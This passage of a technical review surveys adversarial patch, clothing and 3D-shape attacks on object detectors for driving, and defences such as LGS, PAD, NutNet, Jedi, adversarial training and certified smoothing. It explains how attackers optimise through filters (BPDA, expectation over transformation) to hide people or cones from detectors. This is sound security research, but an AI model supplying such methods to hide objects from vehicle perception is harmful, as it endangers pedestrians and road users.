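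In Jing and colleagues' digital tests on photographs of pedestrians, six natural-looking patches cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 96% to between 48% and 74%. PAD brought it back to 68–89%, compared with 59–80% for LGS, and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Against one printable patch on a different detector, YOLOv5s, PAD raised mAP from 28.5% to 84.0%, while LGS lowered it to 18.2%.

The recompression map is of doubtful use against real objects. A camera records a printed patch and the wall behind it through the same lens and compresses them together, so they have no earlier difference in file quality to detect. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this clue weakens in physical attacks and mutual information then matters more. PAD nevertheless cut attack success on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches to 2.27%. Blacking out one of those patches removes a false detection without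 hiding a real object.

NutNet uses an autoencoder to locate patches, whereas MagNet used one to clean the whole image. It splits the image into blocks, reconstructs them and masks the parts that the autoencoder reproduces badly. An autoencoder that is too good would also reproduce the patch, so NutNet uses "destructive training" to make it fail on anything outside a particular set of ordinary images. The risk is that it also fails on harmless objects that those images didn't include.

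### The APDE benchmark

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' own tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on a shared dataset they built, called Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE). They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 patterns, then pasted each pattern into 1,000 images, producing 94,000 images. Most of the patterns are meant to hide people from the detector. The attacker knows the detector but, in the main test, not the defence.

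The table gives average precision for people. "Worst case" is the lowest result for any attack on any detector in the main comparison. The clean-image figures come from the appendix to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | Clean images | Mean under attack | Worst case under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | 30.74% | not given |
| LGS | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% |
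| Jedi | 87.86% | 58.85% | 18.96% |
| PAD | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NutNet | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| NAPGuard | 92.68% | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| SAC | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% |

NAPGuard and SAC are neural networks trained on examples of adversarial patches. NAPGuard draws boxes around the patches, while SAC traces their outlines.

The attacks lower an undefended detector's AP by about 62 points on average. NutNet and PAD each recover nearly three quarters of that loss, LGS about two thirds and Jedi a bit under half. These are large gains for defences that don't modify the detector. The worst-case results in the last column are much less reassuring. They are closer than the mean to what a determined attacker would face, because an attacker can try several patterns and keep whichever works best. LGS's worst result was on DDETR, which was also very weak without a defence, with a mean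 AP of 4.56%.

Zheng and colleagues used LGS to find the suspicious regions but then filled them in, as they did for the other defences, instead of darkening them with Naseer's formula. They did this because, they say, gentle suppression doesn't eliminate patches optimised with the total variation term. The 71.58% in the LGS row therefore measures LGS as a search method. Filling may also explain part of its 6-point loss on clean images, since it completely removes any region wrongly suspected.

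Speed also affects the ranking. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, attribute PAD's slowness to mutual information, which takes roughly the square of the computation needed for entropy. SAC was the fastest defence in the benchmark, but NutNet was also among the quicker ones, which makes it the more credible of the two leading methods for a vehicle.

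NAPGuard drew the most accurate masks by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. This fits poorly with the theory behind local smoothing. A mask doesn't have to match the patch to disable it, and covering some extra background may do little harm. The choice of filling didn't matter much either. Black did slightly better than grey, and repainting gave mixed results.

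Masking the wrong region can do damage, though. PAD loses only 1.3 points on clean images on average, but on YOLOv7 it lost 5 points and NutNet lost 8.4. *False Positives Matter* criticises existing evaluations for neglecting wrongly suspected regions. The criticism seems fair for driving, because a local defence that mistakes a pedestrian's checked coat for a patch can remove most of the pedestrian, whereas JPEG degrades the whole frame slightly.

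The benchmark also covers appearing attacks, where removal has an advantage. Patterns designed to look like a person to the detector gave YOLOv2 an AP of 35.43% for people who weren't there. PAD and NutNet cut this to zero, and LGS cut it to 3.13%.

The other two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, have mathematical guarantees that hold only for patches within a stated size and number. In a separate test with one patch per scene, they reached about 69% AP on YOLOv3, while PAD and NutNet reached about 87%. The comparison is a little unfair to DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, because their guarantees hold against an informed attacker, whereas the 87% result for PAD and NutNet does not.

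### Printed patches and informed attackers

Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 of the patterns and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from angles up to 90 degrees to either side, producing 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences worked better in bright light. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera to within 30 degrees, as a sign would face an approaching driver. AP was 30–50% lower there than at other angles.

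Most defences that had done well digitally, including LGS and NAPGuard, also did well in the APDE test. PAD was the exception, and several other methods beat it. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches and blacked them out too. By contrast, Jing and colleagues had found that PAD beat Jedi and SAC on 1,100 photographs of nine printed patches. Their comparison left out LGS and used images chosen because the attacks worked relatively well in them, which gives less weight to frames where the patch is harmless and a false mask is the main danger. The APDE test has only 18 frames per pattern, so it can't settle the disagreement, but it is a good reason to distrust PAD's digital score.

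In the adaptive tests, the attackers knew each defence in full. The team repeated the published adaptive attacks on five defences, including Jedi and NutNet, and designed new ones for the rest. The attacks easily defeated SAC, and they easily defeated LGS once the attacker added a penalty for roughness. NutNet was more vulnerable than a defence that repairs images with a randomised generative model.

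PAD and Jedi held up better, though probably for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues argue that Jedi relies on patches having high entropy, and that lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the attack. If so, Jedi would be hard to evade. PAD's resistance may owe more to its use of SAM. The team could not calculate gradients through SAM, so they used a cruder attack that optimised the patch to resemble its surroundings. A better attack might be much more effective against PAD.

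### Why natural-looking patches are hard to find

Some attackers use image generators to make patches that look like a dog or a cartoon. Several defences barely react to these. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between natural-looking patches and others, which counts against the common explanation that natural-looking patches lack the high-frequency detail that makes others detectable.

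They propose that the difficulty comes from the data distribution, meaning the kinds of patterns a defence was trained on. To test this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower score means the sets are more similar. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, three noise-like types scored 57–75 against one another, while the two natural-looking types scored 149–173 against the noise-like ones. The training data for a network trained on noise-like patches therefore contains little that resembles the natural-looking ones.

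The noise-like patterns that one attack, TC-EGA, produced against YOLOv2 are an exception that supports the explanation, because they were also far from the others and also got past NAPGuard. Retraining on APDE's more varied patches helps as well. It raised NAPGuard's AP against one natural-looking type from 71.4% to 85.7%, and SAC's AP against a cloak pattern left out of the training set from 4.2% to 71.3%.

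But natural-looking patches are also weak attacks. Without any defence, AP under the two types was 73.5% and 71.2%, so a defence had only about 20 points to recover. PAD recovered roughly half to two thirds of them, not far below the share it recovered against noise-like patches. SAC failed, recovering almost none. The distribution argument also fits trained networks better than LGS, which is not trained and reacts only to gradients. The comparison of natural-looking and noise-like patches did not include LGS.

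### When there is no patch to find

Local smoothing assumes that the adversarial pattern is small, that it differs from its surroundings, and that the object will still be recognisable once the pattern is removed. Physical attackers can violate each of these assumptions.

The assumption that a pattern covers only a small part of the object is the easiest to break. A perfect mask leaves the detector four fifths of a pedestrian to work with if the pattern covers one fifth, but if the pattern covers nine tenths, the mask hides the pedestrian as effectively as the attack would have. Repainting doesn't help, because Jedi fills the masked area with surrounding colours, which would turn the pedestrian into background. Even within APDE, the defences found large patches more easily than small ones but detected fewer of the people wearing the large ones. When Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern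 over a whole shirt and trousers, it defeated LGS in 83% of frames and Jedi in 88%.

PAD's settings also limit the size of the regions it can black out. It marks about a fifth of the image's pixels as suspicious and blacks out a region only if more than half of the region's pixels are marked, so a region larger than about two fifths of the image can hardly ever qualify. A patch seen from a distance is rarely that large, but the side of a painted van could fill that much of the frame at a junction.

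Chiang and colleagues point out that adversarial patches can be smooth and low-frequency, which limits both gradient and entropy methods. For example, if the sharpest edge in a scene is a jump from black to white between neighbouring pixels, a change of 255 levels, the LGS cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to an average change of about 25 levels per pixel. A pattern that fades from black to white over 11 pixels changes by only about 23 levels per pixel, so LGS does not alter it. A patch 50 pixels wide has room for four such fades. The success of roughness penalties against LGS suggests that such coarse patterns can often still fool a detector.

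The assumptions fail most completely for an object whose 3D shape has been altered. The adversarial traffic cone made by Cao and colleagues (2021) can be one plain colour all over. Its surface then has weak gradients and low entropy, and the same camera captures both the cone and the road around it. The shading may be slightly unusual, but the whole object is adversarial, so there is no boundary between adversarial and benign parts. APDE contains only flat patterns pasted into photographs, so its scores don't measure how well LGS, PAD or NutNet would work against such a cone.

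Detecting anomalies more accurately wouldn't make the method work here. If NutNet did flag the cone's shading as anomalous, it would mask the cone, and the car's detector would receive an image of an empty road. Deleting the suspicious points from a LiDAR scan would have the same result. A system could treat a suspicious region as a possible obstacle and brake for it, which would at least be safe, but the defence would then be a second detector with its own false alarms instead of a way to clean the first detector's input.

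## The case for counting only tests against an informed attacker

Most of the results so far come from tests in which the attacker optimised the pattern against the detector alone, without planning for a filter. A third camp gives these results very little weight. If g is the transformation and f the detector, the vehicle runs f(g(x)) on every frame x. A fixed g is one more layer in front of the network, and an attacker who knows about it can optimise against f(g(x)) as easily, or almost as easily, as against f(x). A non-adaptive test measures how well an attack on one system carries over to a slightly different one, which is weak evidence of how hard the second system is to attack directly.

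It is realistic here to assume an informed attacker, because someone who wants to hide an object from a production car can buy the car and examine its software.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set out the standards for this position in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds with knowledge of the defence, after it is completely specified, and within a stated threat model (what the attacker knows and may change). They think any convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and training method and submit inputs to it. They also reject limits on computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

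A non-adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but it can't show that the defence works, because a different attack might succeed. An adaptive test has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since someone may later find a better attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore suggest running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but the figure to report is 0%, because an attacker who can try both will fool the network on every image.

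### How an attacker optimises through a filter

These attacks follow a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the detector's confidence the most. The attacker computes it backwards from the detector's output, through each layer, to the image. To account for a defence g, the attacker replaces L_adv(t(S′)) with L_adv(g(t(S′))) in the formula for physical attacks and leaves the rest unchanged. The only difficulty is computing the gradient through g.

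An attacker can compute gradients directly through some filters. An autoencoder is itself a neural network. A median filter copies one of the pixels in its window to the output, so the gradient passes to that pixel. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, made the median filter part of the classifier and ran the usual attack.

Rounding, the core of both bit-depth reduction and JPEG, is harder for an attacker to handle. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. He and colleagues first worked around this by optimising without the rounding. After each step, they rounded the current image and checked whether it still fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest change.

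The second method replaces rounding with a smooth approximation. The attacker optimises the probability of each permitted brightness level instead of the level itself, because probabilities can change gradually and so have a usable gradient. On handwritten digits, this succeeded on every image at every bit depth from 1 to 7, though it needed changes roughly two to four times as large as the first method did.

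BPDA, which Naseer and colleagues used against LGS, is more general. It keeps the real filter going forwards and puts a smooth approximation in its place only for the gradient. If the filter's output looks much like its input, the approximation can be no filter at all:

∇ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ f(x) at g(x̂)

With 3-bit rounding, for example, the filter turns a pixel of brightness 100 into 109. The attacker computes the gradient at 109 and finds that a brighter pixel would help. Raising the pixel from 100 to 102 doesn't change the filter's output, but the gradient still points the same way, so the attacker keeps going. After 14 steps of 2, the pixel reaches 128 and the output jumps to 146. The search takes longer because each step is slightly wrong. The real filter has to stay in the forward direction, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions made the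 attack much weaker or caused it to fail entirely.

Random transformations need one more technique. A gradient computed for one random resizing may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws:

∇ E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[∇ f(t(x))]

This attack again uses expectation over transformation, but with the defender's random choices instead of random viewpoints. Xie and colleagues had thought it computationally impossible to attack a large number of their 12,528 resizing patterns at once. Their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues drew random patterns during the attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, without changing any pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

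Physical attackers already average over distances and angles, and averaging over a random filter as well requires only more computing. An attacker who knows that a vehicle smooths its images, but not how strongly, should also be able to use this method by optimising over several kernel sizes at once.

A badly done adaptive attack also makes a defence look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs, including a success rate that does not rise when the attacker may make larger changes, a success rate below 100% when the changes are unlimited, and random guessing that finds adversarial images where the gradient search finds none. It would be worth checking for these signs wherever a local defence survived an adaptive test, as PAD did against the crude attack that Zheng and colleagues had to use.

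### The defences that fell in 2017 and 2018

Xu and colleagues recommended feature squeezing partly because rounding and median smoothing remove different kinds of change. Warren He and colleagues attacked each filter separately and then the combined detection system, using up to 100 correctly classified images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. Their attacks succeeded on every image in all the configurations below.

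They measured the size of each change as an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table converts their average distances into a typical change per pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 35 | 4.3 |
| Median smoothing (3 by 3 on MNIST, 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10) | 12 | 0.9 |
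| Both filters, as a detection system | 43 | 2.8 |

Median smoothing did not force the attacker to make larger changes, and a 5 by 5 window on MNIST made the attack easier. Bit-depth reduction forced the attacker to make changes about three to four times as large, but changes of 4 levels are still invisible in a photograph.

The combined system rejects images whose classification changes too much after filtering. On CIFAR-10, the classification of adversarial images changed less than that of ordinary ones, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225, so no threshold could have rejected the adversarial images while accepting the ordinary ones. Defeating the combined system also took a smaller perturbation than defeating bit-depth reduction alone. This looks odd, because an image that gets the same wrong answer with and without rounding also defeats rounding by itself. The first attack on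 bit-depth reduction was therefore probably not the best available, and all the figures in the table are best read as upper limits on what an attacker needs.

Combining unrelated defences did little better. He and colleagues combined three published detectors of adversarial images and flagged an image if any of them classed it as adversarial. Evading all three required a change about 60% larger than fooling an unprotected network, but the change was still imperceptible. The combination added little partly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Images built to evade one also evaded a second 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

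MagNet's security argument was more careful. Meng and Chen reported accuracy above 99% on MNIST at every strength of C&W attack they tried, and they claimed that the defence was robust even if the attacker knew it was in use, provided the exact weights of its autoencoders stayed secret. The defender would train several autoencoders and pick one at random. Carlini and Wagner tested this claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* by training 32 autoencoders of their own. They searched for images that got past all 32, then gave those images to the real defence, which used different autoencoders. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, with changes 37% and 50% larger than an unprotected network required. Keeping the weights secret helped little because autoencoders trained for the same task missed much the same adversarial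 images.

The same paper shows that a learned cleaning step can enlarge the perturbation it is meant to remove. Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a network trained to restore adversarial images to their ordinary appearance. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away. The attack had caused APE-GAN to make faint lines in the input more pronounced.

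Some of these defences failed even against an uninformed attacker. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, left feature squeezing out of the optimisation and only raised the attack's confidence setting, κ. An attack normally stops once the wrong class is just ahead. With κ, it continues until the wrong class leads by a margin of κ, so that class can stay ahead even if a filter then weakens the pattern. Xu and colleagues had tested feature squeezing with κ at 10.

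| κ | C&W success on MNIST | κ | C&W success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 15% | 30 | 78% |
| 30 | 64% | 50 | 96% |
| 40 | 87% | 70 | 100% |

A related attack called EAD did better at low settings and reached 97% on MNIST. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports that MagNet failed against attackers who did not know about it. So the early non-adaptive tests were flawed both because the attacker was unaware of the defence and because the attacks stopped too soon. The second flaw matters for physical objects because the maker of a visible patch has no reason to stop at the minimum change.

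In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), Xu and colleagues cautioned that their success did not rule out effective attacks. Athalye and colleagues found wider problems when they examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise unusable. The team broke six of these completely and one partly.

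These earlier results all concern image classifiers and digital noise. An attacker who can set every pixel of a file exactly has far more control than one with a printer, so the success rates don't transfer to physical objects. The methods still apply, though, and a more recent study shows similar ones working on cloth.

### Adversarial clothes

Zhang and colleagues began with FNC, a defence that clips unusually strong signals inside the detector and so is not an input transformation. They attacked it with square patches of different sizes on photographs of people. At the usual size, where the patch's side is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, FNC kept AP above 53% even against an adaptive patch, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When the sides were 50% longer, non-adaptive patches still left AP above 60%, but adaptive patches brought the defended detector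 down to the undefended level. A tester who used only non-adaptive patches would have concluded that FNC handled large patches well.

People don't normally walk around behind a large board, so the team moved to clothes. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a person, printed it on fabric and had the fabric made into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful in a frame if Faster R-CNN returned no person box with both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. The published percentages are all consistent with a small sample of 128 frames in total.

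The table compares clothes optimised on the undefended detector with clothes optimised on an ensemble of three models: the undefended detector, the detector with FNC, and one trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

| Defence | ASR, undefended-detector clothes | ASR, ensemble clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 69.53% |
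| UDF | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 98.44% |

IDBD searches for regions with high entropy and strong gradients, UDF surrounds the image with a trained border, and APE filters signals inside the detector. For every set of clothes, the results with SAC and NAPGuard are exactly the same as with no defence, so presumably neither ever detected the clothes as a patch.

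The LGS row is the most useful for the argument about filters. LGS looks like a good defence against the first set of clothes, cutting the ASR from 96% to 28%, but it hardly helps against the second, where the ASR is still 83%. These are raw success rates with no ordinary clothes for comparison, so some of the missed detections could come from LGS damaging the image. Such damage can't explain much of the 83%, though, because with a third set of clothes, optimised on FNC, the detector behind LGS missed the wearer in only 13% of frames.

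LGS was not in the ensemble, so this isn't strictly an adaptive attack on LGS. Optimising against two unrelated defences produced a pattern that happened to survive LGS too. An attacker who included LGS would probably do at least as well, so those who would count only informed-attacker tests could fairly say that the experiment understates their case.

The digital results for the same defence are quite different. On rendered images, AP with LGS was 0.87% for the first clothes and 1.19% for the ensemble clothes, so LGS appears useless against both. The digital test used AP, which false boxes also lower, while the physical test counted only misses, but this change of score explains little of the difference. If the detector had found 72% of the rendered wearers, as it did the real ones, an AP below 1% would have required about 80 false boxes for each correct one.

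More likely, the real clothes were a weaker attack than the rendered ones. Folds, ink and real lighting may have degraded the pattern enough for LGS to defeat it, though not enough to save the undefended detector. Jedi showed the opposite gap. It had the best AP of all nine defences on the rendered ensemble clothes, at 17.24%, but failed in 87.5% of real frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute its good digital result to unrealistic rendering. Digital scores can evidently understate or overstate how well a defence works on real objects.

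The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on and showed the camera less of the pattern. The ensemble clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence when seen from directly in front. LGS improved noticeably beyond 6 metres, while Jedi and IDBD did better close up.

### JPEG against an informed attacker

The clothes study did not test JPEG. A recent adaptive test of JPEG used robot control policies in simulation, not object detectors. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Their patch covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. Without a defence, it caused the robot to fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. This figure is the corrected ASR, with completed tasks in place of detections.

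They then compressed the images at five JPEG qualities. At quality 75 and above, the patch still succeeded in 75–100% of cases on two of the four groups of tasks and in 38–94% on a third. At qualities of about 50–60 and below, its success on these three groups dropped to 0–12%. On the fourth group, which has longer tasks, its success levelled off at 16–21%, even at quality 10. Without a patch, the robot completed 71–100% of its tasks at every quality, so the compression was not simply disabling it.

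Finally, they put JPEG inside the optimisation at quality 50. The ASR rose from 2% to 28.7%.

The non-adaptive test, in which JPEG removes almost the whole attack, is plainly too optimistic. But 28.7% is still far below 99.8%. Tae and Lee conclude that JPEG can serve as a simple mitigation that needs no training, though not as a general defence against adaptive attackers. That seems reasonable for a system that would otherwise have no protection.

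Those who count only tests against an informed attacker would answer that 28.7% is a lower limit, because it is the result of one adaptive attack at one quality setting and a better attack could only raise it. A safety case has to consider what the best attacker can do, and the history of feature squeezing gives little reason to expect the first adaptive attack to be the best.

A second reply to this view is that physical limits may restrict how far an attacker can adapt. In the experiments by He and colleagues, bit-depth reduction forced the attacker to make larger changes. This barely hindered a digital attacker, since the changes stayed invisible. A physical attacker has to stay within the colours a printer can produce, or within a few centimetres of an object's original shape, and must make one pattern work from every viewpoint. If the filter makes the necessary change exceed those limits,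 the attacker cannot adapt to it.

This reply is much stronger for shapes than for printed patterns. A patch can already use the full range from black to white, which leaves plenty of room for larger changes. The constraints also overlap, because coarse patterns both print well and survive smoothing. The ensemble clothes still raised the ASR against LGS from 28% to 83% after printing, sewing and movement. The reply may well hold for adversarial 3D shapes, where the attacker faces tighter limits, but this is still a conjecture. Cao and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on smoothing with their traffic cone.

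### Training the detector on attacked images

If a fixed filter is only another layer, the natural alternative is to change the detector. Adversarial training does this by solving two problems at once:

minimise over θ: E_x [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner step finds the change δ that most increases the detector's error L on an image x with correct boxes y. The outer step adjusts the detector's weights θ to reduce that error, so training includes the attack from the start. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, the standard version of this training for classifiers kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perturbation limit of 8 levels, while several of the other defences fell to between 0% and 9% at the same limit.

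Standard adversarial training uses faint noise over the whole image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted it to physical attacks on detectors. For each training image, their method works as follows:

1. Choose a square at a random position inside an object's bounding box. About half the objects get one, so the detector also keeps practising on unaltered objects.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the half where the gradient is largest, since changes there do the most harm.
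3. Alter the pixels in those small squares by up to 64 levels out of 255, in the direction that increases the detector's error.
4. Add faint noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.
5. Update the detector on the result.

They tested Faster R-CNN with many defences, giving the attacker full knowledge of each. AdvPatch is a patch on the person's body, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover the clothes. The figures are average precision (AP) for detecting people. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

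| Defence | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Against an informed attacker, the detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. The two patches were optimised separately, so the size of the difference may not mean much, but there is no sign that LGS helped. Jedi again worked fairly well against a patch. Against the clothes, every defence in the table that cleans the input failed almost completely, and only the two trained detectors kept a substantial share of their AP.

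Training on ordinary square patches without noise was less effective, with an AP of 35.4% under AdvPatch and below 2% under both kinds of clothes. Adding the faint noise raised AP to 72.8% under AdvPatch and to 24.9% and 19.5% under the clothes, and selecting the small squares by gradient accounts for the rest of the improvement. Enlarging the training patches to resemble clothes worsened the results, possibly because a large patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has little to learn from.

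PBCAT requires retraining the detector, so it lacks the main practical advantage of a filter, which leaves the detector unchanged. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards and had to start from a network that had already been through adversarial training on ImageNet. No such network was available for the YOLO detectors, so Li and colleagues left them out. The benefit also varies by detector, with AP under AdvTexture reaching only 16.8% on DN-DETR. The loss on ordinary images is small, at 0.8 points here.

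Nearly all the evidence comes from digital tests. Li and colleagues argue that this is sufficient, because printing errors and lighting weaken real attacks, so a defence that works digitally should work even better outdoors. Jedi's result on the ensemble clothes is a counterexample. Li and colleagues' own physical test consists of four videos of people in adversarial clothes. The trained detector found the wearer in most frames, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The older form of adversarial training also looked excellent in the clothes study, with an attack success rate of 5%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attacker included the defence in the optimisation.

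### Proofs for camera and LiDAR together

A proof can rule out better attacks within its stated limits, which an adaptive test can never do. In *COMMIT* (2025), Huang, Chu and colleagues published what they describe as the first such proofs for detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR.

They use randomised smoothing, adding noise to both the image and the LiDAR points and taking the median confidence over many noisy copies. (This median is over the detector's outputs and has nothing to do with median smoothing of pixels.) Random noise blurs the difference between two similar inputs. If one input differs from another by M_x in the image and M_p in the point cloud, both measured as L2 distances, and the noise strengths are σ_x and σ_p, then the median confidence on the second input is at least the p-th percentile of confidences on the first, where

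p = Φ( −√( (M_x ÷ σ_x)² + (M_p ÷ σ_p)² ) )

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root comes to 1, p is 16%. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies give a confidence above 0.8, the median stays above 0.8 for every change of that size, whatever the attacker does.

Huang and colleagues applied this in 62 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator to a car ahead that turns by up to 30 degrees either way, or that stands between 10 and 15 metres away. Because they could not test every angle, they divided the range into steps of 0.1 degrees, ran 1,000 noisy copies for each step, and used the formula to cover the angles in between. The table gives the share of scenes that have a guarantee at 95% confidence.

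| Detector | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: accurate box | Distance: detected | Distance: accurate box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 99.71% | 0% | 85.48% | 0% |

"Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "accurate box" means an IoU of at least 0.5. Fusion helps overall, but only CLOCs is guaranteed to draw an accurate box over the full ranges, and only in about half the scenes. A detector with a guarantee of 0% may still work. Smoothed MVX-Net drew an accurate box in every scene at the angles and distances tested, but the proof was too loose to confirm it.

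The larger limitation is that the proofs cover only the turning and changes in distance of ordinary cars, not adversarial objects. The formula shows why the proofs can't extend to patches, which change hundreds of pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, switching even one pixel from black to white changes the image by about 1.7. With the noise strength of 0.25 used for turning, the square root is then about 7, and p is practically zero.

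An adversarial shape causes a different problem because it has so many parameters. Huang and colleagues say their method extends to any change that a fixed set of parameters can describe, which includes deforming a mesh. But the method divides each parameter's range into small steps and checks the combinations. Rotation has one parameter, while a mesh with 100 movable corner points has 300, and even ten steps for each would give 10^300 combinations.

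## The camera-and-LiDAR experiment with an adversarial traffic cone

Filters may be most likely to stop an informed attacker when the attack relies on an object's shape, because the attacker can change the shape only so much before the object stops looking ordinary. In 2021, Cao and colleagues introduced the adversarial traffic cone and tested filters against it. They filtered the camera image, and in some tests the LiDAR scan as well, and counted how often the camera and LiDAR networks both still missed the cone. Median smoothing worked best, cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of an ordinary cone.

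Several details of the experiment give reason not to take the 66% at face value, either as evidence that filtering helps with no downside or as evidence that it fails two times in three.

### The attack

The attack, MSF-ADV, starts from a 3D model of a cone 1 metre high and half a metre wide. It moves each corner point of the model by up to 2 cm along each axis until neither the camera network nor the LiDAR network detects the cone. The average corner point ended up 3.28 cm from where it started, close to the maximum of 3.46 cm for a point moved 2 cm along all three axes.

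The filter tests targeted the two networks in Apollo 5.5, which were the hardest to fool of the four pairs in the study. This pair failed to detect an adversarial toy car in 91% of scenes, compared with 93–97% for the other pairs.

The scenes came from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car with a camera and a LiDAR on its roof. Cao and colleagues picked 100 scenes, each a single camera image with its matching LiDAR scan, in which the system always detected the ordinary cone. They rendered the cone into both the image and the scan, usually 7 metres ahead of the car, which is the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. With no defence, the system missed the adversarial cone in all 100 scenes.

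In one of the study's side experiments, the team moved the cone's corner points at random, by about the same average distance as in the attack, and the cone escaped detection in only 8% of scenes. This suggests that the attack depends on a particular arrangement of shifts, so a filter that disturbed this arrangement enough could make the cone detectable again.

The adversarial cone's shape doesn't depend on fine, jagged detail. The attack penalises neighbouring corner points for moving differently, which kept the cone's average curvature at 0.69, slightly below the ordinary cone's 0.72. Without the penalty, the curvature was 1.68, and the attack succeeded no more often. The team also ran the finished shape through a mesh simplifier, a program that redraws a surface in less detail, and the attack still worked in 92% of scenes.

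### The four filters

| Filter | Applied to | Settings, from mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Image and LiDAR scan | 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits |
| Median smoothing | Image and LiDAR scan | Seven kernel sizes from 5 to 35 |
| JPEG compression | Image only | Quality 90 down to 10, in steps of 10 |
| Autoencoder reformation | Image only | Four networks, each compressing more than the last |

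The kernel size is the width of the window over which the filter takes its median. KITTI's colour camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a cone 7 metres away appears about 100 pixels high and 50 wide. At that distance, a shift of 2 cm covers about 2 pixels. If the filter ran on the full-size image, even the smallest window was more than twice as wide as the largest shift.

The largest window spans 34 cm at that distance. A median filter erases anything that fills less than half its window, so if the cone is roughly a triangle, this setting removes about the top third of it. The window sizes therefore range from plausible to badly damaging, and they exclude the gentler 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 windows that Xu and colleagues had used on classifiers.

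Smoothing a point cloud is less straightforward because the points don't sit on a grid. Cao and colleagues describe taking a median around each LiDAR point, with the same kernel sizes. They don't say whether the neighbourhood consists of the nearest points in space or the neighbouring returns in the scan, or whether the filter changes a point's position, its intensity or both. These choices matter because the LiDAR network uses the height, intensity and number of points in each column of its grid.

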